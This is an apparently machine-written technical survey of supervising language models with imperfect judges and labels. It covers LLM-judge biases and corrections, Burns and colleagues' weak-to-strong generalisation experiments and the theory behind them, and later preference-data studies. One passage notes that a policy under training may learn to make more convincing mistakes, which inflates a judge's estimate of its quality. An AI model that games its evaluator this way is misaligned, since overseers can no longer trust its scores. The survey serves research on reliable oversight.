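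Suppose k is zero and the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a total difference of 1. The elaborate answer may be better by 1 and the judge unbiased, the answers may be equally good and c may be 1, or the elaborate answer may be worse by 1 and c may be 2. More comparisons with other answers can't distinguish these cases, because raising c by any amount and lowering the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount changes none of the predictions. A reward model trained on these labels learns only the sum of quality and bias.

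Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but contained no more information about c. The developer can detect position bias, however, by showing the same pair in both orders and seeing whether the verdict changes.

Statistical corrections for length depend on an assumption, usually that length is unrelated to quality. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that were identified, from 52% to 43%. The same kind of correction helps when length is misleading. In one part of LLMBar, a set of test pairs, the worse answers are designed to look attractive. There, a correction for length and formatting, fitted with gold labels, raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the correct choice from 58% to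 86%.

A developer can avoid the assumption by presenting the same content in a terse form and an elaborate one. Any consistent preference between them must come from the judge's taste, because the quality is the same. With this design, Xu and colleagues could estimate c from the comparisons. *Judging the Judges* compares formatted and plain answers in the same way.

A developer can test a judge for bias by changing one feature of an answer, such as rewriting a medical answer in a more confident tone, and seeing whether the verdict changes. This reveals biases only for features that she thinks of and can change without changing the answer's quality. It can't reveal a false belief about two medicines, because changing the claim about them also changes whether the answer is correct.

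### Reference answers, panels and trusted labels

If a judge doesn't know the answer, the most direct remedy is to give it one, so that it only has to compare two texts. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), judges saw the correct answers while they graded short factual replies. They agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of those with several. An expert still has to write the reference answer, but the same answer can be used to grade every reply to that question, including thousands produced during training. Reference answers are much less useful for essays or business plans, where a good reply may look nothing like the reference.

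A panel of different judges needs no expert, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time reach 89.6% by majority vote if their errors are independent, and stay at 80% if they always err together. If every judge gives the same wrong answer to 10% of questions, no panel of any size can exceed 90%. Of the studies Soumik reviews, one found that diverse panels were more reliable, while another found that adding perspectives can strengthen some biases. The convergence that Goel and colleagues measured suggests that choosing judges from different companies may not make them independent.

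Better prompting also helped in Soumik's tests. The best method had the judge score the answers on five criteria and explain its reasoning, then repeat the process with the order of the answers swapped. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie. On MT-Bench, this raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's resulting 71.0% agreement was the highest in the study. Measuring agreement with people's choices wouldn't reveal errors that people and models share.

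A few trusted labels can show whether a correction is safe to use. Xu and colleagues apply their length correction only if it matches a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. In 6,000 trials with ten trusted comparisons, this rule never applied the correction where length was a real sign of quality. But even with 40 trusted comparisons, it applied the correction only 59% of the time when length was misleading.

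Trusted labels can also correct a judge's average score directly. If a judge approves 90% of correct answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones, J is 0.4, and the model's true accuracy is

(share approved + share of wrong answers rejected − 1) / J.

Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones. If it approves 70% of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is (0.7 + 0.5 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.5 − 1), or 50%. Fiedler warns against reusing the two rates for another model. If a second model is also 50% accurate but makes more convincing mistakes, the judge might reject only 30% of its wrong answers. The judge would then approve 80% of its answers overall, and the old rates would put its accuracy at 75%, which is 25 points too high.

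Fiedler found a real case on the MMLU-Pro biology questions where scores corrected with shared error rates ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and an extension lets them differ between kinds of answer.

Training a policy creates the same difficulty, because each update changes the answers the judge evaluates. If the policy learns to make more convincing mistakes, using the judge's error rates from early answers will overstate the quality of later ones. The developer then needs new gold labels for the later answers, which are the hardest for experts to check.

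## Weak-to-strong generalisation and why a student can outperform its supervisor

When experts can't check a model's answers, a developer may have to train on labels she knows contain mistakes. The trained model might copy the mistakes. But it might also do better than its labels, because a model that already knows a lot about medicine may only need to learn that the developer wants correct medical answers. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI named this second outcome weak-to-strong generalisation and measured how often it happens, using a small model in place of the human annotator.

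### The experiment

Each run has three steps:

1. The researchers train a small model on gold labels for half of a dataset. This model is the weak supervisor, and it then labels the other half.
2. They train a much larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels. The student never sees a gold label.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which stands for the best the larger model can do on the task.

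They then test all three models on fresh examples with gold labels and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the examples right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from gold labels scores 1.

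PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Accuracies of 79.0% for the supervisor, 79.5% for the student and 80.0% for the ceiling also give 0.5, but with 5,000 test questions, chance alone typically shifts an accuracy near 80% by about 0.6 points. A PGR is therefore informative only if the ceiling is well above the supervisor.

All the models were base models, trained only to predict text. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself. The design resembles Cotra's sandwiching but needs no human participants, so researchers can repeat it cheaply on any task that has gold labels.

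### Results on language tasks, chess and preference labels

The first set of tasks came from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Burns and colleagues turned them into yes-or-no questions with about equal numbers of each answer. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. Even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, the PGR was above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%.

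In the chess task, a model read the moves that led to a position and had to name the best next move. Supervisors were trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the students. The PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, the opposite of what happened on the language tasks.

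The chess results also show that a student can beat its supervisor without benefiting from the supervision. The models had already seen many chess games in pretraining, and some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model did with no puzzle training.

The third task used comparisons that people had made to train ChatGPT's reward models. A small reward model learned from half of these comparisons and labelled the other half with its predicted probabilities. A larger reward model then learned from those probabilities. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. For example, if the supervisor matched people's choices on 65% of pairs and the ceiling model on 75%, a PGR of 10% would mean the student matched them on 66%.

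Burns and colleagues concluded from this result that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability. But the gold labels in this task were ordinary human preferences. If ChatGPT's annotators had preferred confident wrong answers, a student that preferred the correct ones would have scored lower. The low PGR therefore shows that students recovered little of the annotators' preferences, which isn't quite the same as failing to recognise good answers. The researchers listed the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question. They also measured only the reward model's accuracy and didn't train a policy with it, so they couldn't tell whether a student with a high PGR would stay accurate when a policy was optimised against it.

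### Three ways to recover more of the gap

No single method worked on all three tasks. The table shows the method that did best on each.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Best method | PGR with that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, widest gap | About 25% (median) | Confidence loss | Nearly 80% (median) |
| Chess | Near 0 to over 40% | Bootstrapping | Higher, especially for large students |
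| Reward modelling | About 10% | Generative fine-tuning | 10 to 20 points higher |

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. It adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss, CE, which measures how far a prediction is from a label:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(prediction, supervisor's label) + α · CE(prediction, student's own rounded prediction).

This is the same as training on a blend of the two labels. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the student gives it 80%, and α is 0.75. The student's prediction rounds to 100%, so the blended label is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%. Training on the supervisor's label alone would have pulled the student down towards 30%.

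α starts at zero, so the student first learns from the supervisor what the task is. It then rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for rounding moves so that exactly half of the examples in each batch count as "yes". This relies on the datasets being balanced, and the researchers consider the adjustment practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

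The confidence loss strengthens whatever prediction the student already favours, as do the sharpening methods that train a model on its own judgement. It should therefore help when the student's own prediction is more reliable than the supervisor's label, and the results mostly fit this. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain training. The loss also helped little, or did harm, on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with gold labels.

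Bootstrapping replaces one large step between supervisor and student with several small ones. The smallest model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which labels new examples for the next. In chess, students had done much better when the gap to their supervisor was small. Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student, with 50,000 fresh puzzles at each step, and accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off. But bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. The reward modelling result is discouraging for the proposal that each generation of models should provide preference labels for the next.

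Generative fine-tuning prepares the student before it sees any labels. The researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and answers in the reward modelling data, including the answers people had ranked worst, without using the preference labels. This is meant to help the student represent the qualities of chat answers more clearly. They gave the ceiling model the same preparation, so the higher PGR doesn't simply reflect extra training. However, some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, which could have shown the student what good answers look like.

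Several standard remedies for noisy labels did not help, including a loss designed to withstand label noise and stronger penalties on changing the model. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when its labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The researchers didn't tune these methods carefully, so the methods might work better with more tuning.

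### Why some errors are hard to copy

Burns and colleagues attribute the students' success to what they learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only need to indicate that this is the question. Answering it correctly can then be easier for the student than reproducing a small model's particular mistakes.

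Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, which supports this explanation. This happened even though larger students had more capacity to copy the mistakes and their training rewarded copying.

A simpler experiment varied how easy the supervisor's errors were to copy. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on fixed numerical features that a language model had computed for science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use them all, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly by ignoring the features the supervisor lacked. Trained on those predictions, the student hardly improved on its supervisor. When the researchers instead used gold labels, flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than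 its labels.

They also created several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. Students copied errors on the longest questions much faster than they copied a small model's natural errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. This agrees with Cho and colleagues' results for length-based flips.

Annotator B's preference for confident answers is more like an error based on length than like a small model's confusion. A strong student can easily recognise a confident tone, so it could learn to copy B's preference from relatively few of his labels.

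### Correcting labels and filling gaps

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguish two ways a student can do better than its labels. It can give the right answer to examples that the supervisor mislabelled (label correction) or left unlabelled (coverage expansion).

They illustrate both with a crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by giving weight only to those two words. It then makes no mistakes on its training labels and learns nothing beyond the rule.

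Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. Suppose a review praises a film about a horrible illness. The rule labels the review negative, but the review's numbers resemble those of other favourable reviews, so the student can copy this error only by mislabelling many of those reviews too. The table gives the rule's error rate and the student's highest error rate in five runs.

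| True sentiment | Rule, labelled reviews | Student, labelled reviews | Student, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones. It did much better than chance on the unlabelled reviews of both kinds.

The theory explains the difference by looking at each review's neighbours, which in this experiment are its possible paraphrases. For any large group of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right, a number c compares the share of mislabelled reviews that have a neighbour in the group with the share of correctly labelled reviews that belong to it. A high c means that mislabelled reviews have plenty of correctly labelled neighbours. If the student gives every review the same verdict as its neighbours, and some further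 conditions hold, then

student's error ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α · (1 − 1.5c),

where α is now the supervisor's error rate on reviews of that class. Without any information about neighbours, the limit would be the disagreement plus α, which could never show an improvement.

For the negative reviews, Lang and colleagues estimated c at 0.85, and the student disagreed with the rule on 12% of them. The formula limits the student's error to 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.27), or 9%, which is below the rule's 11%. A tighter version gives 5%. For the positive reviews, c was 0.50 and the disagreement 29%, so the limit is 37%, above the rule's 33%. The theory therefore predicted correction for the negative reviews but did not guarantee it for the positive ones, and the student corrected the rule only on the negative reviews. However, the researchers had to estimate c with a rough search, and they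 tested only this one kind of task.

The theorem requires the supervisor to be right more than half the time within each class. Annotator B meets this requirement overall, with 65% accuracy, but label correction also depends on which pairs the student represents as similar. If it represents a hard medical pair as similar to easy pairs, most of the neighbouring labels are correct and can outweigh B's error. If it represents hard pairs as a separate group, 70% of the neighbouring labels are also wrong, so the student can't use them to correct the error.

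### Gain and disagreement

A second theory predicts how much the student improves. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that predicts numbers and adjusts only its last layer, leaving the rest of the model fixed. They measure every error as an average squared difference and prove that, under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

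If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The proof rests on Pythagoras's theorem. The supervisor's error splits into a part the student can reproduce and a part it can't. When the student fits the supervisor's labels as closely as it can, it copies the first part and drops the second. The two parts are at right angles, so their squares, 0.12 copied and 0.08 dropped, add up to the supervisor's total squared error. The student doesn't need to detect the supervisor's mistakes to improve on it, because it is unable to reproduce some of them.

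If the student can reproduce all of its supervisor's errors, the disagreement and the guaranteed gain are both zero. This matches the science-question experiment, where the supervisor used a subset of the student's features and the student hardly improved.

Charikar and colleagues make three assumptions. The student must be able to represent the correct answer exactly. The functions it chooses from must form a convex set, meaning the average of any two is also in the set, as it is for linear functions. And the student must find the best fit to the supervisor over all possible examples, not just a sample.

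### What happens when the assumptions fail

If the student's best possible error is ε instead of zero, the upper bound on its error rises by an amount proportional to √ε. When ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, so the increase cancels the gain of 0.08 in the example unless the constant of proportionality is small. Having a finite number of labels adds further terms to the bound. These shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

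Disagreement can also mean that the student has become worse. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles and had an eight-layer network supervise a two-layer one, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student lost. The larger model isn't always the stronger one. With little pretraining data, the eight-layer network learned worse representations than the two-layer one, and disagreement again measured a loss. A developer therefore can't count a student's disagreement with its supervisor as improvement unless she has other reasons to trust the student.

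On real data, the formula was useful but not exact. One test paired the same student with eight different supervisors to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. In every case, the student's error was higher than the formula's prediction, which is the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. For the best supervisor, the formula gave 0.90 and the actual error was 1.07. Still, the supervisor with the lowest predicted student error produced the best student. Choosing a supervisor this way requires gold labels, because the developer needs to know each supervisor's true error.

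The original theorem doesn't cover choices between categories, such as preference labels. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to cross-entropy and measure disagreement as a KL divergence. But their student has to minimise KL(student ‖ supervisor), whereas ordinary training minimises KL(supervisor ‖ student), and the two can lead to different solutions. The theorem also needs a convex set of functions, which a single last layer for classification doesn't provide. They therefore average many such layers, for example 100, and the guarantee holds up to an error that vanishes as the number grows. Because the guarantee is for an unusual training method, it doesn't directly explain the students' performance in the OpenAI experiment.

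A related result limits the gain from above. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for classification that

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C · √disagreement,

where C is a constant. The student can only be much better than its supervisor if it disagrees with it a good deal, yet training on the supervisor's labels reduces exactly this disagreement. Yao and colleagues recommend choosing a good supervisor and not training the student on its labels for too long.

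The same applies to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Another of their bounds shows that if the KL disagreement on yes-or-no questions is 0.01, the student's average gap between confidence and accuracy can differ from its supervisor's by at most 10 percentage points, and if the disagreement is 0.0001, by at most one point. A student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor will therefore be overconfident too, even on questions it could have judged better.

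### Other sources of the gain

More recent theory shows that a student can outperform its supervisor for several reasons. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups: the student has more capacity than the supervisor, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has learned the supervisor's errors. The paper considers a linear student with none of these advantages. That student still can't reproduce its supervisor exactly, because it is trained on only a limited number of labels.

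*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) makes the third explanation precise for a simple kind of neural network. The student learns the simpler components of the supervisor's predictions, up to the complexity of the true task, while the more complicated components of its own predictions barely change from their starting point. If training stops in time, the student doesn't learn the supervisor's errors in those components.

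A student's ability to outperform its supervisor also depends on the source of the supervisor's errors. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates variance, the random error that comes from a particular training sample, from bias, which is systematic. In the regression models studied, when variance dominates the supervisor's error, a student can always achieve an error that falls faster than the supervisor's as the models and datasets grow. A student can also remove some of the bias, but only under narrower conditions.

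*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) is closest to the original explanation because it describes how training on weak labels draws out features that a strong model already has. All four papers analyse linear models or very small networks. Their results make it less surprising that students can outperform supervisors, but can't be used to predict whether a large language model will copy a particular human mistake.

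### Signs that students imitate their supervisors

The students in the OpenAI experiment did copy some of their supervisors' errors. In reward modelling, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy on gold labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the supervisor's systematic errors rather than memorising individual examples.

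Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it would have raised the PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with stopping when agreement with the supervisor peaked on held-out examples. But finding the best moment requires gold labels. The confidence loss made the timing matter less on the language tasks. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, it reduced the benefit of stopping at the best moment from about 15 points to 5.

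On all three tasks and for all sizes of model, Burns and colleagues also found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 85%. Even if the student copied every correct label, it must also have copied wrong labels on 15% of the questions, which is half of the supervisor's mistakes.

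A student's answers can be less accurate than the information in its internal activations. On some of the language tasks, the researchers trained a linear classifier to read the correct answer from those activations. Its accuracy was 72% before the model was trained on weak labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for training the whole model on gold labels. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract, and the classifier was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. However, training the classifier also required gold labels.

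Burns and colleagues expected that, with unlimited training data, the student would imitate its supervisor perfectly and PGR would be zero. This is consistent with the theory because the two settings differ in which parts of the student can change. Charikar and colleagues' student keeps its representations fixed, so it cannot reproduce some of the supervisor's errors however long it trains. In the main OpenAI experiment, every layer could change, and a large enough model could eventually learn to reproduce almost any error. That student's advantage may therefore depend on limited training, which gives a developer reason to worry about simply collecting more weak labels.

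### Why people may be easier to imitate than small models

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising a model beyond human ability. First, future models may be very good at predicting what people will say. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including human mistakes, but its training gives it little exposure to the mistakes of a smaller model. A strong model trained on human labels might therefore easily predict the annotator's choice and give that instead of its own best judgement.

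To test an extreme case, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question on the language tasks that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's opinion. With plain training, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain. A human annotator's verdict will be harder to infer than one printed in the question, but the result shows that a student with all the necessary knowledge can still learn to repeat its supervisor, and that the confidence loss, the best method on these tasks, mostly failed to prevent it.

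The researchers suggested checking the comparison with people directly, for instance by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models. Even this test would cover only some human errors, since a child and a professor probably make different mistakes.

The second difference is that the models had already been trained on human-level work on these tasks. The pretraining data probably contained questions much like those in the science dataset, along with correct answers. The largest models could often do the language tasks about as well when given five examples with gold labels as after full training, which suggests that the knowledge was easy to draw out. A model beyond human ability would have no examples of superhuman judgement to learn from, and its knowledge might be harder to draw out.

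An experiment with images avoids part of this problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were DINO models, which had learned from images without any category labels. The researchers kept the DINO models fixed and trained a linear classifier on AlexNet's labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly, the best student 64.2%, and the same student trained on gold labels 74.9%, so the PGR was 42%. A model can therefore outperform its supervisor on a task it has never seen anyone perform. But the differences between the categories were visible in the images DINO had learned from. Similarly, the student could outperform a lay annotator on the two answers about combining medicines only if its training had taught it something about how the medicines interact.

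## Tests of weak-to-strong training on preference data

Burns and colleagues' reward models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Researchers have since reported much better results on preference data, in one case recovering almost the whole gap. In the easiest of their tests, a small model labels more pairs from the dataset it learned from. It is harder to judge pairs from another dataset or to repeat a result with a much larger model.

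### Labelling the rest of a dataset with a small model

Tao and Li found that OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, could learn from a limited number of human labels and then label pairs for stronger models. The stronger models sometimes did as well as those trained on human labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić tried to make better use of a weak labeller in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*.

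Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B as a weak reward model on 30% of the labelled pairs in a dataset. They used it to label the other 70%, then trained a policy with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters on those labels through DPO or a related method. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and a collection of Reddit summaries. They call all the original labels human, although GPT-4 produced those in UltraFeedback.

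Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimisation, multiplies the loss for each pair by

weight = 2 · (σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − ½),

where r is the supervisor's score. If both answers score the same, the weight is zero and the pair has no effect. A difference of 1 means that the supervisor gives its chosen answer a probability of 73%, so the weight is 0.46. A difference of 3 gives 95% and a weight of 0.91.

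The idea of weighting came from an experiment with filtering. OPT-1.3B averaged 70.0% on the researchers' measure of quality when trained with labels for only the 30% of pairs on which the supervisor was most confident. It averaged 66.7% with the supervisor's labels for every pair and 65.7% with human labels. Weighting then averaged 72.3% across two policies and three sets of prompts, compared with 68.5% for filtering.

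These gains are surprising because the supervisors matched the human labels on only about 65% of pairs. A likely explanation is that the supervisors were more confident on pairs with an obvious difference in quality, where their labels were more often right. Giving less weight to near-ties would then reduce the effect of random errors, much as Yang Gao and colleagues' filter did.

Weighting does less to correct annotator B, who prefers the wrong answer on 70% of hard pairs. A reward model that reproduced his preference rates would give the better answer a probability of 80% on easy pairs and the worse answer 70% on hard ones, so easy pairs would get a weight of 0.6 and hard pairs 0.4. Every hard pair would get the wrong label, and the hard pairs' share of the total weight would fall only from 30% to 22%.

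Afzali and colleagues tested a systematic error of this kind by training the supervisor partly on pairs in which the harmful answer was marked as preferred. When they raised the share of these pairs from 5% to 20%, the policy's score on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it. Weighting made the drop smaller but did not stop the policy from picking up the supervisor's bias.

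The supervisor can also be highly confident when it is wrong. In one example, a user wanted to evade taxes, and the supervisor chose the reply "You can download it from your browser" with a weight of 0.9999. The human annotator had preferred the other answer, though it made little more sense.

### What "better than all the human labels" means

Afzali and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. The table gives gold reward accuracy, their measure of quality, in per cent. The supervisor was trained on 30% of the human labels.

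| Prompts | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weak supervisor | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weak supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Helpfulness | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Both together | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

The weak supervisor led to a higher score in seven of the eight comparisons. However, no person judged the answers. The score, gold reward accuracy, is the share of prompts on which an existing reward model rates the trained policy's answer above that of a fine-tuned starting model. For the HH-RLHF prompts, the reward model was one of the Skywork models from Liu and colleagues.

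The Skywork model was trained on a large, curated set of preferences, whereas the HH-RLHF labels came from crowd workers. A policy could therefore score higher because its labels contained fewer mistakes or because they were closer to the Skywork model's preferences. GPT-4 also favoured the weighted method, by an average of 4.7 points over the best alternative, but its preferences may differ from people's. Testing whether people would prefer the new policies would require human evaluation.

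Differences between the starting models also complicate the comparison. Before DPO, each policy learned to imitate the answers its own labeller had chosen, so a labeller that chose worse answers would produce a worse starting model, which would be easier to beat. A direct comparison between two Qwen2.5-7B policies avoids this problem. In that comparison, the reward model preferred the weighted policy's answers on more than half of the prompts in each of the four sets.

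The paper's most striking claim is that using 20% of the human labels can give better results than using all of them, but the two scores, 70.3% and 69.7%, come from single runs. When Afzali and colleagues scored larger policies on three separate parts of the test set, the standard deviation between the parts was mostly between one and five points, so a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance.

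In all these experiments, the supervisor labelled existing answers. Afzali and colleagues also had the supervisor label new answers that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy wrote during training. On HH-RLHF prompts, this policy scored 55.1%, compared with 85.3% for a policy trained with a ready-made reward model. On Reddit summaries it scored 46.2%, so training left it worse than its starting model. The ready-made reward model also had only half a billion parameters, so the supervisor's size can't explain the failure.

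Afzali and colleagues blame the difference between the policy's new answers and those the supervisor had learned from, the same problem that led Lee and colleagues to try direct RLAIF. This limits how useful the method is to a developer with a very capable model, who wants the policy to write better answers than those in an old dataset.

### From one dataset to another

Le and colleagues directly tested whether students stay accurate on unfamiliar pairs. They used two reward models as supervisors, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, and each taught a reward model with 8 billion parameters from the same family. Three datasets covered helpfulness (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF), and three covered harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF).

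Each run followed Burns and colleagues' design within a single dataset. The researchers then tested the student on unseen pairs from that dataset (its home dataset) and from the two other datasets about the same quality. Datasets can differ greatly even when they use the same name for the quality. For example, preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 but 56 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

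Le and colleagues used three measures:

- home gain = student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy on the home dataset
- transfer gain = student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy on another dataset
- net transfer = transfer gain − any loss on the home dataset

One Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with Burns and colleagues' confidence loss was 8.06 points more accurate than its supervisor on HH-RLHF helpfulness, but 2.12 points less accurate on HelpSteer3 itself. Net transfer is the transfer gain minus any such shortfall on the training dataset, so this student's was 5.94 points. If a student does at least as well as its supervisor on the training dataset, net transfer equals the transfer gain.

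With plain training on the supervisor's labels, students gained on the dataset they were trained on in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and model family. In 18 tests of these nine students on other datasets, the gain was smaller than on the training dataset in seven and larger in eleven. In the worst case, a Llama student that had gained 3.09 points on HH-RLHF harmlessness gained nothing on RAIL.

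A student can also improve on its supervisor and still have poor accuracy. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with plain training was right on 75.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54.4% of HH-RLHF helpfulness pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The HH-RLHF result still counted as an improvement because the supervisor was right on 53.0% of those pairs.

The weak labels explain only part of that drop. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels reached 61.0% on the same HH-RLHF pairs, and one trained on HH-RLHF's own gold labels reached 72.6%. The student scored 18.2 points below the best result, with 6.6 points due to the weak labels and 11.7 to the change of dataset.

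Across all 24 transfers, students with plain training were on average 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on gold labels from the new dataset. Weak labels accounted for 1.2 of these points and the change of dataset for the other 5.2. Even with gold labels, preferences learned from one dataset carry over only partly to another.

That counts against training a reward model on easy pairs and using it on hard ones. But the problem isn't mainly weak supervision, and the datasets differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

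### When the performance gap nearly disappears

The same experiments show that PGR becomes unreliable when the supervisor is almost as accurate as the ceiling. The table gives accuracy on the home dataset, averaged over three runs. In SEAM, the student writes reasons for and against the answers, and the supervisor uses them to choose a label. The anchoring penalty is Le and colleagues' own method.

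| Student, dataset and method | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3, anchoring penalty | 74.03 | 79.34 | 77.60 | 67.2% |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF, confidence loss | 87.97 | 88.05 | 89.20 | 1,537.5% |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF helpfulness, SEAM | 71.05 | 71.31 | 67.63 | −1,315.4% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the student's accuracy was 1.23 points above its supervisor's, a modest gain. But the ceiling model's accuracy was only 0.08 points above the supervisor's, so the PGR was more than 1,500%. The test set has 1,222 pairs, so 0.08 points is about one pair. If the ceiling model had misjudged two more pairs on average, it would have been 0.08 points below the supervisor, and the PGR would have been about −1,500% with the same student accuracy. If it had judged ten more pairs correctly, the PGR would have been about 137%.

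The accuracies of the supervisor and the ceiling model also varied by almost half a point between runs, several times the gap between the two models. Results are therefore easier to interpret when researchers report the three accuracies along with the ratio, as Le and colleagues do. An average PGR over many datasets needs particular care, because one value like these can outweigh all the others.

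A PGR above 100% isn't always an error, because the gold labels used to train the ceiling model also contain mistakes and disagreements. A student trained on a supervisor's probabilities may learn a smoother version of the same preferences and do slightly better than the ceiling model.

### Keeping the student close to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset overwrites general knowledge that the student would need on another. To prevent this, they added a penalty for changing the student's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a text:

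loss = preference loss + λ · average squared change in activations.

The penalty was based on how much the student changed from a frozen copy of the original model, measured only at the final layer and on the words of the two answers. The constant λ, which sets the penalty's strength, worked best at 0.0001, the weakest value tried, since stronger penalties kept the student from learning the preferences. The extra pass through the frozen copy made training about 14% slower.

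On average, students trained with the penalty were as accurate as models trained on gold labels when tested on the dataset they were trained on. On other datasets, the penalty reduced the accuracy loss caused by weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2, but it could not recover the 5.2 points lost to the change of dataset.

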